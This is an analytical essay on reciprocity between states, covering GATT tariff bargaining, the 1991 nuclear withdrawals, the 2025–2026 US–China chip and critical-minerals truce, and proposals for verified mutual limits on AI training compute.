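Under either method, bargaining could delay tariff cuts that a state would otherwise have made alone. Most economists think that a country gains from lowering its own tariffs whatever others do, but a government that cuts early has nothing left to offer in exchange for others' cuts. In his notes, Keohane quotes Arthur Dunkel, the GATT's director-general, who argued in 1984 that it made no economic sense for a country to react to foreign barriers by keeping its own economy inefficient. Dunkel also allowed that postponing liberalisation might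 pay if it induced other countries to liberalise sooner.

### Answering a breach, and excluding free riders

The GATT's members could easily detect a default. Governments publish their tariffs, and an exporter that is overcharged at the border finds out with the first shipment and complains to its government. The injured state could then withdraw concessions of roughly equal value. In 1963, for example, after the European Economic Community had raised its charges on imported poultry, a GATT panel put the lost American trade at $26 million a year, a figure between the two sides' estimates. The United States raised its duties on brandy, light trucks and two starch products. Since the most-favoured-nation clause also applies to tariff increases, American officials chose goods that came mainly from the Community to limit the harm to other countries. Both sides had accepted the panel's figure,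 and the dispute went no further. The 25% duty on light trucks, however, was still in force more than half a century later.

Tariff cuts suit general treatment because each country can bargain for concessions that make up for part of what it gives up. That is harder with rules on subsidies or public purchasing. A government that opens its public contracts to foreign bidders gives up a large benefit, and no principal supplier can offer enough in return to make up for most of it. In the Tokyo Round, which ended in 1979, negotiators therefore wrote separate codes on such subjects, and each government could choose which to sign. Those that signed the code on public purchasing opened contracts to one another's companies and could exclude companies from other countries.

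The United States also used the subsidies code conditionally. It required proof that subsidised imports had injured an American industry before it imposed extra duties on them, provided the exporting country had accepted the code's obligations. India signed the code in 1980 without promising to limit its export subsidies, and the United States refused to apply the injury test to Indian goods. India complained that the refusal breached the most-favoured-nation clause, and the two governments settled in 1981. Conditional codes prevent free riding only if members can tell who has really joined, and they give outsiders less reason to support the wider system.

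### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

According to Crescenzi and colleagues, Robert Axelrod and Keohane argued in 1985 that governments cooperate more easily in economic dealings because they expect those dealings to last longer, the stakes vary less, information about the other side is more reliable and news of a change arrives faster. Security agreements usually lack these advantages. Yet the 1991 withdrawals, the largest cut in nuclear weapons, came from matched announcements, with no treaty and almost no verification.

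On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range arms that armies and navies would use in battle. President Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar Soviet measures on 5 October. Boris Yeltsin reaffirmed and extended them for Russia on 29 January 1992, after the Soviet Union dissolved. These statements are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The table combines the pledges described in the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* and Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*.

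| Weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | Bring home and destroy all artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all artillery shells, tactical missile warheads and mines | Reaffirmed |
| Ships and attack submarines | Remove all in normal circumstances; destroy some, store the rest | Remove all and put them in central storage | Destroy a third |
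| Aircraft | Remove those of land-based naval aircraft; cut the stock of bombs by about two-thirds | Store those of land-based naval aircraft | Halve the stock; store the other half if the United States reciprocates |
| Air-defence missiles | No corresponding pledge | Store all warheads and destroy a portion | Destroy half |

The two sides matched classes of weapon and did not try to match numbers. The United States had nearly 5,000 tactical weapons overseas in 1991, according to the Arms Control Association, while estimates of the Soviet total ran from 12,000 to almost 21,700. If they had insisted on equal numbers, they would first have had to agree on how many weapons each possessed. Nobody closely measured the value of what was exchanged, but the exchange was still reciprocal, since Gorbachev answered promptly, within eight days, and Yeltsin made one of his measures conditional on an American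 response.

### What made quick matching possible

Each government wanted most of these cuts for its own reasons. Sokov and Potter write that after the failed coup of August 1991, American officials feared that Moscow might lose control of its weapons, and Soviet officials shared that fear. The Popular Front of Azerbaijan, a loose opposition coalition, had already tried to seize nuclear weapons, and the Soviet military had begun moving tactical arms out of most of the republics. Both governments also wanted to save money, and the American army had less use for short-range weapons in Europe as the Cold War ended.

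In prisoner's dilemma terms, the temptation to defect was therefore small. Washington wanted Soviet warheads in secure storage more than it wanted to keep its own artillery shells, and it lost little by moving first. Bush also reserved the right to return weapons to ships in a crisis and left some nuclear bombs in Europe. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had proposed eliminating all the tactical weapons at sea, but Pentagon civilians insisted on keeping a good part of the cruise-missile warheads in storage.

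The procedure was also short. Small teams on both sides prepared the measures, and neither president needed legislative approval. According to the National Security Archive (2016), Bush's steps took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, so Soviet officials already knew they could accept much of what they heard.

Two later attempts to repeat the method suggest that it depended heavily on the circumstances of 1991. In November 2001, George W. Bush offered to cut the American arsenal by two-thirds without a formal agreement, citing his father's initiatives. Vladimir Putin agreed to match the cut but wanted a treaty, and the two settled on a very short one in 2002. In January 2013, Barack Obama proposed that both countries declare a reduced limit of 1,000 warheads. Russia refused to discuss it without also addressing missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. By then Russia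 had no urgent reason to reduce its arsenal, and it wanted something specific in return.

### What the lack of checks cost

In his 1991 reply, Gorbachev offered to negotiate a binding and verifiable treaty on tactical nuclear weapons. The United States was not ready for such talks, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved. The two governments did agree to discuss their progress, and the Los Angeles Times reported in *Leaders Approve Ways to Verify Arms Cutbacks* that this would let Washington track the Soviet cuts. But they never exchanged figures for their starting stocks. From 1997 they used a joint NATO-Russia council to share the percentages by which they had reduced their stocks, but this stopped after the Kosovo war in 1999.

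Russia has claimed since 2004 that it cut its tactical weapons by 75%, but a percentage means little without a starting figure. A cut of that size would have left 3,000 weapons from a stockpile of 12,000, or about 5,400 from one of 21,700. Outside estimates of the overall result also differ widely. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that perhaps 17,000 weapons were withdrawn from service, while Sokov and Potter credit the initiatives with a reduction of at least 25,000.

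The parties also discovered that they meant different things by the "central storage" they had promised. American officials took it to mean sites far from the bases where missiles, ships and aircraft were stationed. The Russians took it to mean any site under the Defence Ministry department that looks after nuclear weapons, including some at naval bases. A warhead stored beside the submarine that could carry it might therefore meet the Russian definition but breach the pledge as the Americans understood it. Inspectors could have reported where the warhead was, but they could not have settled which definition applied. Treaty negotiators would probably have had to argue about the phrase before anyone signed.

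Russia's account of its obligation changed too. In the spring of 2004, Russian diplomats said implementation was almost complete. Six months later, the Foreign Ministry described the initiatives as a goodwill gesture and said Russia was no longer bound by them. In 2007, the general responsible for the stockpile said Russia had finished destroying the warheads of its ground forces, and Sokov and Potter think he was probably right. In 2018, the ministry said the initiatives remained fully relevant.

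American judgments of Russia's compliance with its 1991 pledge have varied. The State Department complained in 2005 that Russia would not say what had become of its artillery shells, mines and air-defence warheads. The Arms Control Association notes that the department's 2017 report did not repeat the complaint. In 2020 American officials concluded that Russia had kept nuclear warheads for its ground forces. They inferred this mainly from its new short-range missiles, which can carry such warheads. A later report found Russia in compliance, according to *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* in Arms Control Today. An outsider cannot tell whether Russian conduct changed, the intelligence improved or officials read the pledge differently.

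There was also no agreed response to a breach. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) uses "violation" for breaches of legal obligations, which may give rise to legal remedies. For political commitments such as these, it generally uses only "adherence". The United States could protest or restore its own weapons. It did not restore them, and in 2003 it finished destroying the ones it had promised to destroy.

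The clearest loss for the United States was in bargaining power. By 2016 it had about 500 tactical bombs left, while Russia had some 1,850 tactical weapons in 2017 and had made further talks conditional on the removal of the American bombs from Europe. The United States had given up whole classes of weapon without a treaty, so it had few left to offer in exchange for Russian cuts, much as Dunkel's early liberaliser has no tariffs left to trade.

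Even so, Sokov and Potter judge that the initiatives succeeded and made deeper cuts than any treaty had. A treaty would have taken years, and in autumn 1991 the weapons were at their most vulnerable to theft. The uncertainty was tolerable because both countries kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons, so a few hundred hidden artillery shells could not have decided a war between them.

### Osgood's graduated steps

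In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to start such exchanges and called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. A state announces that it intends to reduce tension, then takes a series of small conciliatory steps on a published schedule. It invites the rival to respond but does not dictate how. It continues for a while even if the rival does not respond, takes larger steps if the rival reciprocates, and resists firmly if the rival tries to exploit it. Each step must be easy for the rival to verify and small enough that the state can still defend itself.

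With the earlier payoffs and a w of 0.9, suppose a state stuck in mutual defection cooperates for three rounds regardless of what its rival does, losing 1 point in each unanswered round. If the rival never responds, the state loses 2.7 points in present value. If the rival joins in from the third round and cooperation lasts, the state gains 14.3 points. Trying is therefore worthwhile when the chance of success is above about 16%. But if the state lost 10 points in each unanswered round, it would end up worse off even when the attempt succeeded, which is why Osgood wanted the steps to be small.

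Bush's announcement resembled GRIT in being public, inviting a reply and leaving the country's main deterrent intact. It differed in being a single large package, most of which outsiders could not verify, and in coming after relations between the two countries had already improved a great deal. The episode therefore provides little evidence about whether small concessions can soften a hostile rival.

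Laboratory evidence for GRIT is mixed. Crescenzi and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which Warner Wilson had teams of students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against opponents following set strategies. He expected the best results from two conciliatory versions of tit-for-tat, which returned to cooperation after at most two or three defections in a row. Plain tit-for-tat and a harsher rule that punished each defection twice both drew more cooperation than the conciliatory versions did. However, Osgood recommended announcing intentions in advance, which Wilson's conciliatory players could not do. In an earlier study of 70 pairs playing 300 rounds, Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah found that players who had fallen into mutual defection often returned to cooperation on their own.

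### Whether great powers answer in kind

Political scientists have tested reciprocity between states by coding thousands of reported events as friendly or hostile and checking whether one government's acts predict the other's. Crescenzi and colleagues reproduce a table of the older studies of the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Four of the studies found reciprocity as a general norm, four found none, and the others found it only among some of the states.

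Later work remained divided. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman (1990) found that all three powers tended to answer cooperation with cooperation, and that none became more cooperative after hostile treatment. All three also strongly tended to go on behaving as they had before. In the same year, Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward found no short-term reciprocity. Each government's past conduct explained its behaviour better than recent exchanges did. Relations drifted around a normal level, and crises disturbed them only temporarily. This pattern is closer to diffuse than to specific reciprocity, although it does not show that the governments felt any obligation to one another.

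The studies may disagree partly because they group events over different periods. During the Cuban missile crisis, governments responded to each other within days, which a study of yearly totals would miss. Event records can also make it look as if two governments are exchanging favours when both have become friendlier for another reason, such as a shared worry about a third country. Few of these studies can match a particular concession to the one made in return, as is possible with a GATT schedule or the two speeches of 1991.

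When states do respond to each other, they often react more strongly to hostility than to cooperation. Ward found in 1982 that the superpowers answered conflict more routinely than cooperation, and Russell Leng found in 1993 that states in crises returned coercion more strongly than conciliation. A government that relies on its rival to reciprocate out of habit is therefore more likely to have its threats returned than its favours, so it has good reason to state in advance what it expects in return for a concession.

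Goldstein estimated in 1995 that great powers typically return less cooperation than they receive, and calculated that partial reciprocity can sustain cooperation almost as well as full reciprocity when both sides care enough about the future.

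## The exchange of chip controls for critical minerals between the United States and China

The United States and China each restrict exports that the other's industry needs, and since November 2025 both have suspended some of those restrictions under a truce. The United States restricts the most advanced AI chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs, and China restricts metals and minerals used in chips, satellites and weapons. Both governments publish their export rules with dates, so observers can often tell which move a government was responding to.

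### From the first chip controls to the Busan truce

The Biden administration imposed the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. Companies needed a licence to sell advanced processors to China, which officials normally refused. The administration later tightened these rules several times. On 3 December 2024, a day after one such round, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain very hard materials to the United States, and began reviewing graphite shipments more strictly. The American broadcaster VOA reports that observers widely saw this as retaliation. China chose goods for which it was a leading supplier. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites US Geological Survey estimates that in 2025 China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined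 antimony.

In 2025 a tariff war became entangled with this dispute. After President Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world in April, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets. Each country's tariffs on the other exceeded 100% for a time. At the end of September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they owned. On 9 October China announced much wider controls on rare earths and new ones on battery materials, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff from November.

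Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to undo much of this for a year. According to Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025), China would pause the October controls in exchange for the United States pulling back from the wider blacklist. The United States also halved the 20% tariff it had imposed over the fentanyl trade and dropped the threatened 100% tariff. China promised to end its investigations of American chip companies and to buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year for three years.

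The formal steps followed within two weeks. The Turkish broadcaster TRT World reported that China suspended the October controls on 7 November and, on 9 November, suspended the 2024 mineral ban until 27 November 2026. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule on 10 November.

The main chip controls stayed in force. Chivers (2025), in *China to suspend controls on rare earth exports*, noted that Trump said China still could not buy high-end Nvidia chips. China suspended a ban it had introduced in response to chip controls, and in return got lower tariffs and relief from the newest blacklist rule.

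### How the two sides made unlike goods equivalent

The negotiators could not have used market prices to decide how much gallium was worth one shipment of chips. The United States buys gallium in small quantities, so its price is a poor measure of what American manufacturers would lose without it. Instead, the negotiators traded suspensions. Each side suspended, for about the same period, measures that it had recently introduced, and could judge the deal by whether it was better off than in the tense weeks before the Busan meeting. Bush and Gorbachev had done something similar in 1991, when they matched classes of weapon without counting warheads.

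If a government can obtain a concession by withdrawing a new restriction, it has a reason to introduce restrictions that it can later withdraw. The Affiliates Rule and the October rare-earth controls were only weeks old when the presidents met, and suspending them returned the two countries roughly to where they had been in the summer. Neither government necessarily planned this, but each now knows that it can trade a new restriction for a concession. Simply counting the suspensions as cooperation would therefore overstate the two countries' progress.

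The two governments also described the bargain differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. But Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that China's general licensing requirements remained, as did a separate ban on exports to American military users. An American official expecting elimination and a Chinese official offering a suspension could each believe they had understood the deal correctly, much as the Americans and Russians did over "central storage".

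Some parts of the truce do have a common unit, such as tonnes of soybeans, which both sides can count. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September 2026 to discuss reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. Trade negotiators have practised this kind of measured exchange since the 1930s. Progress on the tariff cuts has been slower than on the suspensions. When Trump and Xi met again in November, the first official accounts gave no starting date for the cuts, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

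### The H200 licences

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, an offer he had withheld at Busan. The H200 can train advanced models but is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began to review applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, an independent tester had to check the chips in the United States, and the US government charged a 25% tariff on chips that entered the country on their way to China.

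The United States approved ten Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but for months almost no chips arrived. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible in July. The Chinese government had its own import licences, which it likewise granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that it let the first chips through to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but that most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

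Sales then rose briefly. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of the supposed ceiling, while about 600,000 remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

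Americans disagree about whether selling these chips is a concession. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that sales keep China dependent on American technology and that a ban would strengthen Chinese chipmakers. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that China will build its own chip industry regardless, and that sales give China a large boost in the meantime. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) describes both positions and includes a comment by the financial analyst Louis-Vincent Gave, who compared Huang's approach to that of a drug dealer who wants power over his customers.

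If Huang is right, the United States gains from each sale and Beijing has reason to refuse the chips. If Amodei is right, the United States gives something up and Beijing should want them, at least for some years. Beijing has let in some chips but blocked most, which suggests that it sees something in both arguments. Either way, an American licence was worth much less to the Chinese government than the number of chips it covered implied. Most of what the United States offered was never delivered, although neither side had broken a promise.

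### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies can also use chips they cannot buy by renting computing power from data centres in other countries, many of them in Southeast Asia. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such rentals could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Hindustan Times reports the institute's estimate that smuggled chips could provide another 7% by the end of 2027, which would bring the combined share to about two-fifths. These figures are forecasts, and the one for smuggling must be especially rough because smugglers do not report their sales.

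On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule restricting large rentals of this kind. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Most sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted.

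The rule applies to chips that are already installed. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre may need new permission if it starts to use them for Chinese customers. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes, so some rentals may continue.

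Rented computing power fits specific reciprocity better than sold chips do, because a data centre can cut off a customer the same day. Minerals fall in between, since a manufacturer uses up its gallium and must buy more, but can stockpile it if it expects supplies to be cut off.

The rule came during a friendly year in US-China relations. Trump and Xi had already met in May and September. On 23 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would run until 10 January 2027 instead of expiring on 10 November. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Bessent thought at the time that China was meeting its soybean pledge but falling short on other farm goods. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) notes that BIS issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he was to meet Xi for the third time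 that year.

| Date in November 2026 | Move |
|---|---|
| 9 | China extends the pause on its October 2025 rare-earth controls to 10 January, as both governments formalise the longer truce |
| 16 | BIS issues the rule on overseas data centres |
| 17 | China's Foreign and Commerce Ministries protest and threaten a response; Nvidia says that it has stopped shipping Hopper chips to China |
| 19 | Trump and Xi hold talks in Shenzhen |
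| 23 | Nvidia reinstates Huang, who had resigned over an affair with an alleged Chinese spy, after Trump lobbies for his return |
| 24 | China extends the suspension of its mineral ban to 27 January; a Chinese airline subsidiary orders 50 Boeing jets |
| 25 | The United States proposes a 20% tariff on many Chinese goods |
| 26 | China calls for talks and reserves the right to respond |
| 30 | China announces export controls on some legged robots from 29 December |

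### What each side can see

The two governments mostly exchange official acts under the truce. Neither needs inspectors or spies to learn that the other has reversed one, and each can respond within days. If China restores the mineral ban, its Commerce Ministry publishes a notice and American importers find out when their shipments stop. If the United States raises a tariff, exporters see the new rate at the border.

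Less formal conduct is harder to judge. A Chinese official can take months over a mineral licence, and the buyer may be unable to tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary backlog. Diverted chips are even harder to trace. On 1 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions from members of Congress in private. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied. The Korea Times' *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026) adds that Huang denied knowingly selling restricted chips to any customer that would divert them. Smuggling breaks American law, but stopping it was not among the commitments that the White House announced after Busan, so it is doubtful that smuggling counts as a Chinese breach of the truce.

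The two governments can also disagree about whether a known act is a breach. China's Commerce Ministry said that the November rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. The American commitments that Hindustan Times reported from Busan did not include a promise to add no further chip controls. China may have been referring to something Trump told Xi in private, but outsiders cannot check that. A joint inspection body would not help here, because nobody disputes what the United States did.

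Chinese officials also had to decide which part of the US government was responsible for the rule, and tit-for-tat gives little guidance when parts of the other government act in opposite directions within a week. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, although it came out under the Commerce Department's name. A week later, Trump helped bring back the best-known American advocate of chip sales to China. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University blamed the rule on domestic pressure and a power struggle between departments.

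### Two months at a time

The original suspensions ran for about a year, and the Chinese extensions of November 2026 for two months. Each restriction returns when its suspension ends unless someone acts to stop it. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, warned companies that the Affiliates Rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS took further action. China's mineral ban works the same way, so Beijing could have reinstated it in response to the November rule by taking no action for three more days.

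This makes retaliation easier, and the threat of it more credible, because a government does not have to announce anything hostile or defend a new restriction at home. But it also means that the truce could end because negotiations stall or a ministry is distracted, even if neither president wants it to.

Short terms both strengthen and weaken the shadow of the future. They let each side respond quickly to a breach, which limits what the other can gain from it. But they also create more occasions for the truce to fail. If every renewal has a 90% chance of success, a truce renewed annually has a 90% chance of getting through the year, while one renewed every two months must pass six deadlines and has a 53% chance (0.9⁶). To match the annual truce, each two-month renewal would need about a 98% chance of success. The real gap is probably smaller, since a government risks less by agreeing to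 two months than to twelve.

A 90% chance of another round is still well above the two-thirds that tit-for-tat needed in the earlier example, so short renewals can sustain exchanges that benefit both sides within each round, such as tariff relief for mineral shipments. But they do little to support longer-term commitments. A company is unlikely to build a magnet factory that depends on Chinese metals if the supply is secure only until January.

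Both countries are therefore trying to depend less on each other. American officials urge other economies to find mineral suppliers outside China, and Beijing pushes its technology companies to use domestic chips. As these efforts succeed, each government will have less leverage over the other, which will weaken the threat that sustains the truce.

The deadlines also differ by 17 days. The tariff truce and the pause on rare-earth controls expire on 10 January 2027, while the mineral suspension lasts until 27 January. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) describes the November extension as aligning the dates, but it kept the gap that was in the original dates. The gap may be an administrative accident, but it allows Beijing to see what Washington does about tariffs before deciding on gallium.

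### Why China held back in November

China's ministries treated the November rule as a breach, but a week later China extended the mineral suspension. Generosity towards an apparent defection would explain the extension. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told reporters that China was showing "some patience" while the United States decided what it wanted, and that American agencies had different practices. This patience is close to Peeler's positive reciprocity, or checking before retaliating. However, Zhou also said China might still act, depending on how badly the rule hurt Chinese companies.

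Zhao Minghao of Fudan University described China's approach as closer to delay. In his view, China was keeping the dispute over AI chips separate from the truce and retained a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American measure went further. Waiting had practical advantages because the damage depends on how strictly BIS enforces the rule, and the 90 days it gave existing operators run until about 17 February 2027, after both Chinese deadlines. Xi must also prepare for a Communist Party congress in 2027 and would benefit from calm relations abroad.

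Others put more weight on the two presidents' personal relationship. Xi greeted Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, breaking nearly five decades of precedent. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Trump was Xi's best option because divisions inside the administration were driving the new curbs. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought that China had probably planned the mineral extension before Huang's reinstatement but might have announced it early as a message to Trump. Hindustan Times found no evidence that the two events were connected, and Zhao denied that China was rewarding Huang's return.

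If the truce does rest on personal ties, it may not outlast Trump's presidency, which has two years left. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the Congress that sits from January 2027 to press for stricter chip controls. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, who called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year, did not expect summits to change the American decision to compete with China.

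A simpler reading fits the dates at least as well. The two governments had agreed in September to extend the truce by two months, and the United States kept its tariff relief in place. China then extended its own measures by exactly two months. On this reading, China was returning one American concession in kind, as specific reciprocity requires, and had not yet responded to the chip rule. This explains why the extension was so short, while generosity would not. It is also compatible with delay, because China could keep its word on minerals while it waited to see how much the rule would hurt it.

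Later events have not settled the matter. The 20% tariff that the United States proposed on 25 November could rise to 40% if talks fail, but is unlikely to apply before February or March 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *New US Tariffs Threaten Truce with China*. China's only reply so far is the one in the table. Its new export controls on legged robots are weak evidence of retaliation for the chip rule, because they do not single out the United States and cover only robots above certain thresholds, such as a top speed of 20 km/h. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) gives national security and non-proliferation as the reasons for the controls, while *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) suggests that Beijing may want to exploit its near-monopoly in many robotics supply chains. The controls also give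 China another restriction that it could later agree to suspend.

A better test may come if BIS refuses most of the licences while Trump remains friendly. China would then probably retaliate if it was only waiting, or hold back again if it depends mainly on Trump.

### What neither side gave up

The two countries have traded access to goods and a pause in the tariff war, but neither has restrained its own AI development in return. American chip controls are meant to slow China's progress and place no limit on American developers. The H200 licences increased the computing power available in China, and none of the conditions that Financial Express lists concerned how capable a model the buyer could train. Beijing's import restrictions may have slowed some Chinese developers, but Beijing imposed them to reduce dependence on American chips. AI safety came up at the same summits, but the two governments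 treated it as a separate subject.

The truce has lasted more than a year, even though the two rivals distrust each other and both consider the goods vital. The conditions that helped it last would mostly be absent from an agreement to restrain AI development. Each government can read the other's export rules and can restore its own restrictions at once if the other cheats. A secret training run would not appear in any official notice. Even if the United States discovered one, stopping new chip sales would leave the chips already in China running, and a Chinese ban on gallium would take months to hurt an American developer whose data centres were already built.

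An offer to sell China more chips might also not persuade it to agree to limits on how it uses them, since in 2026 Beijing turned away most of the chips it could have had without any such limits. Its protest over the November rule suggests that it values rented computing power more, which the United States could also withdraw if China broke the agreement.

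## Proposals for mutual limits on AI computing power

Two research groups have proposed in detail how the United States and China could each restrain AI development in return for the other doing the same. Both proposals would limit compute, because the chips used to train AI are physical and so harder to copy or hide than software. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that it is technically feasible for governments to measure compute and that only a few companies have much of it.

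### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California have drafted a treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They believe that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their treaty would stop progress towards such AI, possibly for decades, until researchers can make it safe.

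The draft limits the number of calculations a training run may use, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve the run in writing at the facility, after checking that its code uses only techniques on an approved list. The draft bans anything larger. The upper limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed it. Many of those are open-weight models that nobody can recall, so the draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on training them further.

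The two sides would also accept matching rules on chips. The draft counts chips in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing speed of one Nvidia H100. Within 120 days, every member would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) to a declared site open to inspectors. Running at full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, which limits how much computation an owner could do on a cluster small enough to stay undeclared.

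The United States and China would join first and govern the agreement together, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the two countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The founders would therefore recruit other states with offers of security and access to AI infrastructure, and with sanctions if necessary. Only members could own large clusters, much as only signatories of the Tokyo Round code could bid for one another's public contracts. No government is ready to sign such a treaty, so Scher and colleagues also propose working toward it in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency measures.

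Violations would lead first to a dispute process, then to diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and finally to other measures to disrupt the offender's project. Members would not have to prove intent, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence.

Tit-for-tat would work badly here because a state that believes superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone gains nothing by answering a rival's secret project with one of its own. It has to threaten something else, and the sanctions and sabotage in the draft agreement would be hard to use against a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

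### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the American non-profit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, tells a story in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The story is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that the authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 3% to 15%.

The proposed bargain begins in 2029. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them, and within a year the two governments account for every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Meanwhile, both sides suspend all new training but keep running existing models (inference), while each installs devices in the other's data centres that can distinguish inference from training. Most other countries join by the end of the year.

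In the story, training resumes in 2030 at monitored sites. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, the two countries cap how capable models may be and raise the cap at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, they stop raising the cap and use those systems to study how to make more powerful ones safe. The pause lasts until about 2040.

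It is less clear who would decide when to raise the ceiling. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A explains at length how governments would see all use of compute but has no decision procedures. Suppose that auditors agree on what a new model can do, but the US government considers it safe and the Chinese government doesn't. Under the November draft, either side could refuse, so the model would not be trained further. Plan A would also need a rule for such disagreements, and a veto would let whichever state was behind hold the other back.

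### Counting chips and finding undeclared sites

Inspectors would start with the supply chain. A handful of companies design AI chips and a handful of factories make them, so inspectors can compare factory output with sales records and declarations. They would need access to the records but no new technology. About 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that owners could declare, according to an estimate in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), which summarises an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A.

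The rest is harder to trace. In Plan A's story, about 1% of sales cannot be traced, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had scrapped the chips. Satellite images later reveal half of the missing chips, and the two governments offer cash and amnesty for the remainder. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the governments could locate 98.5% of chips, a slightly lower figure. No one has tested either estimate in a real count, and the smuggling described in the last section suggests that the records for chips already in China are poor.

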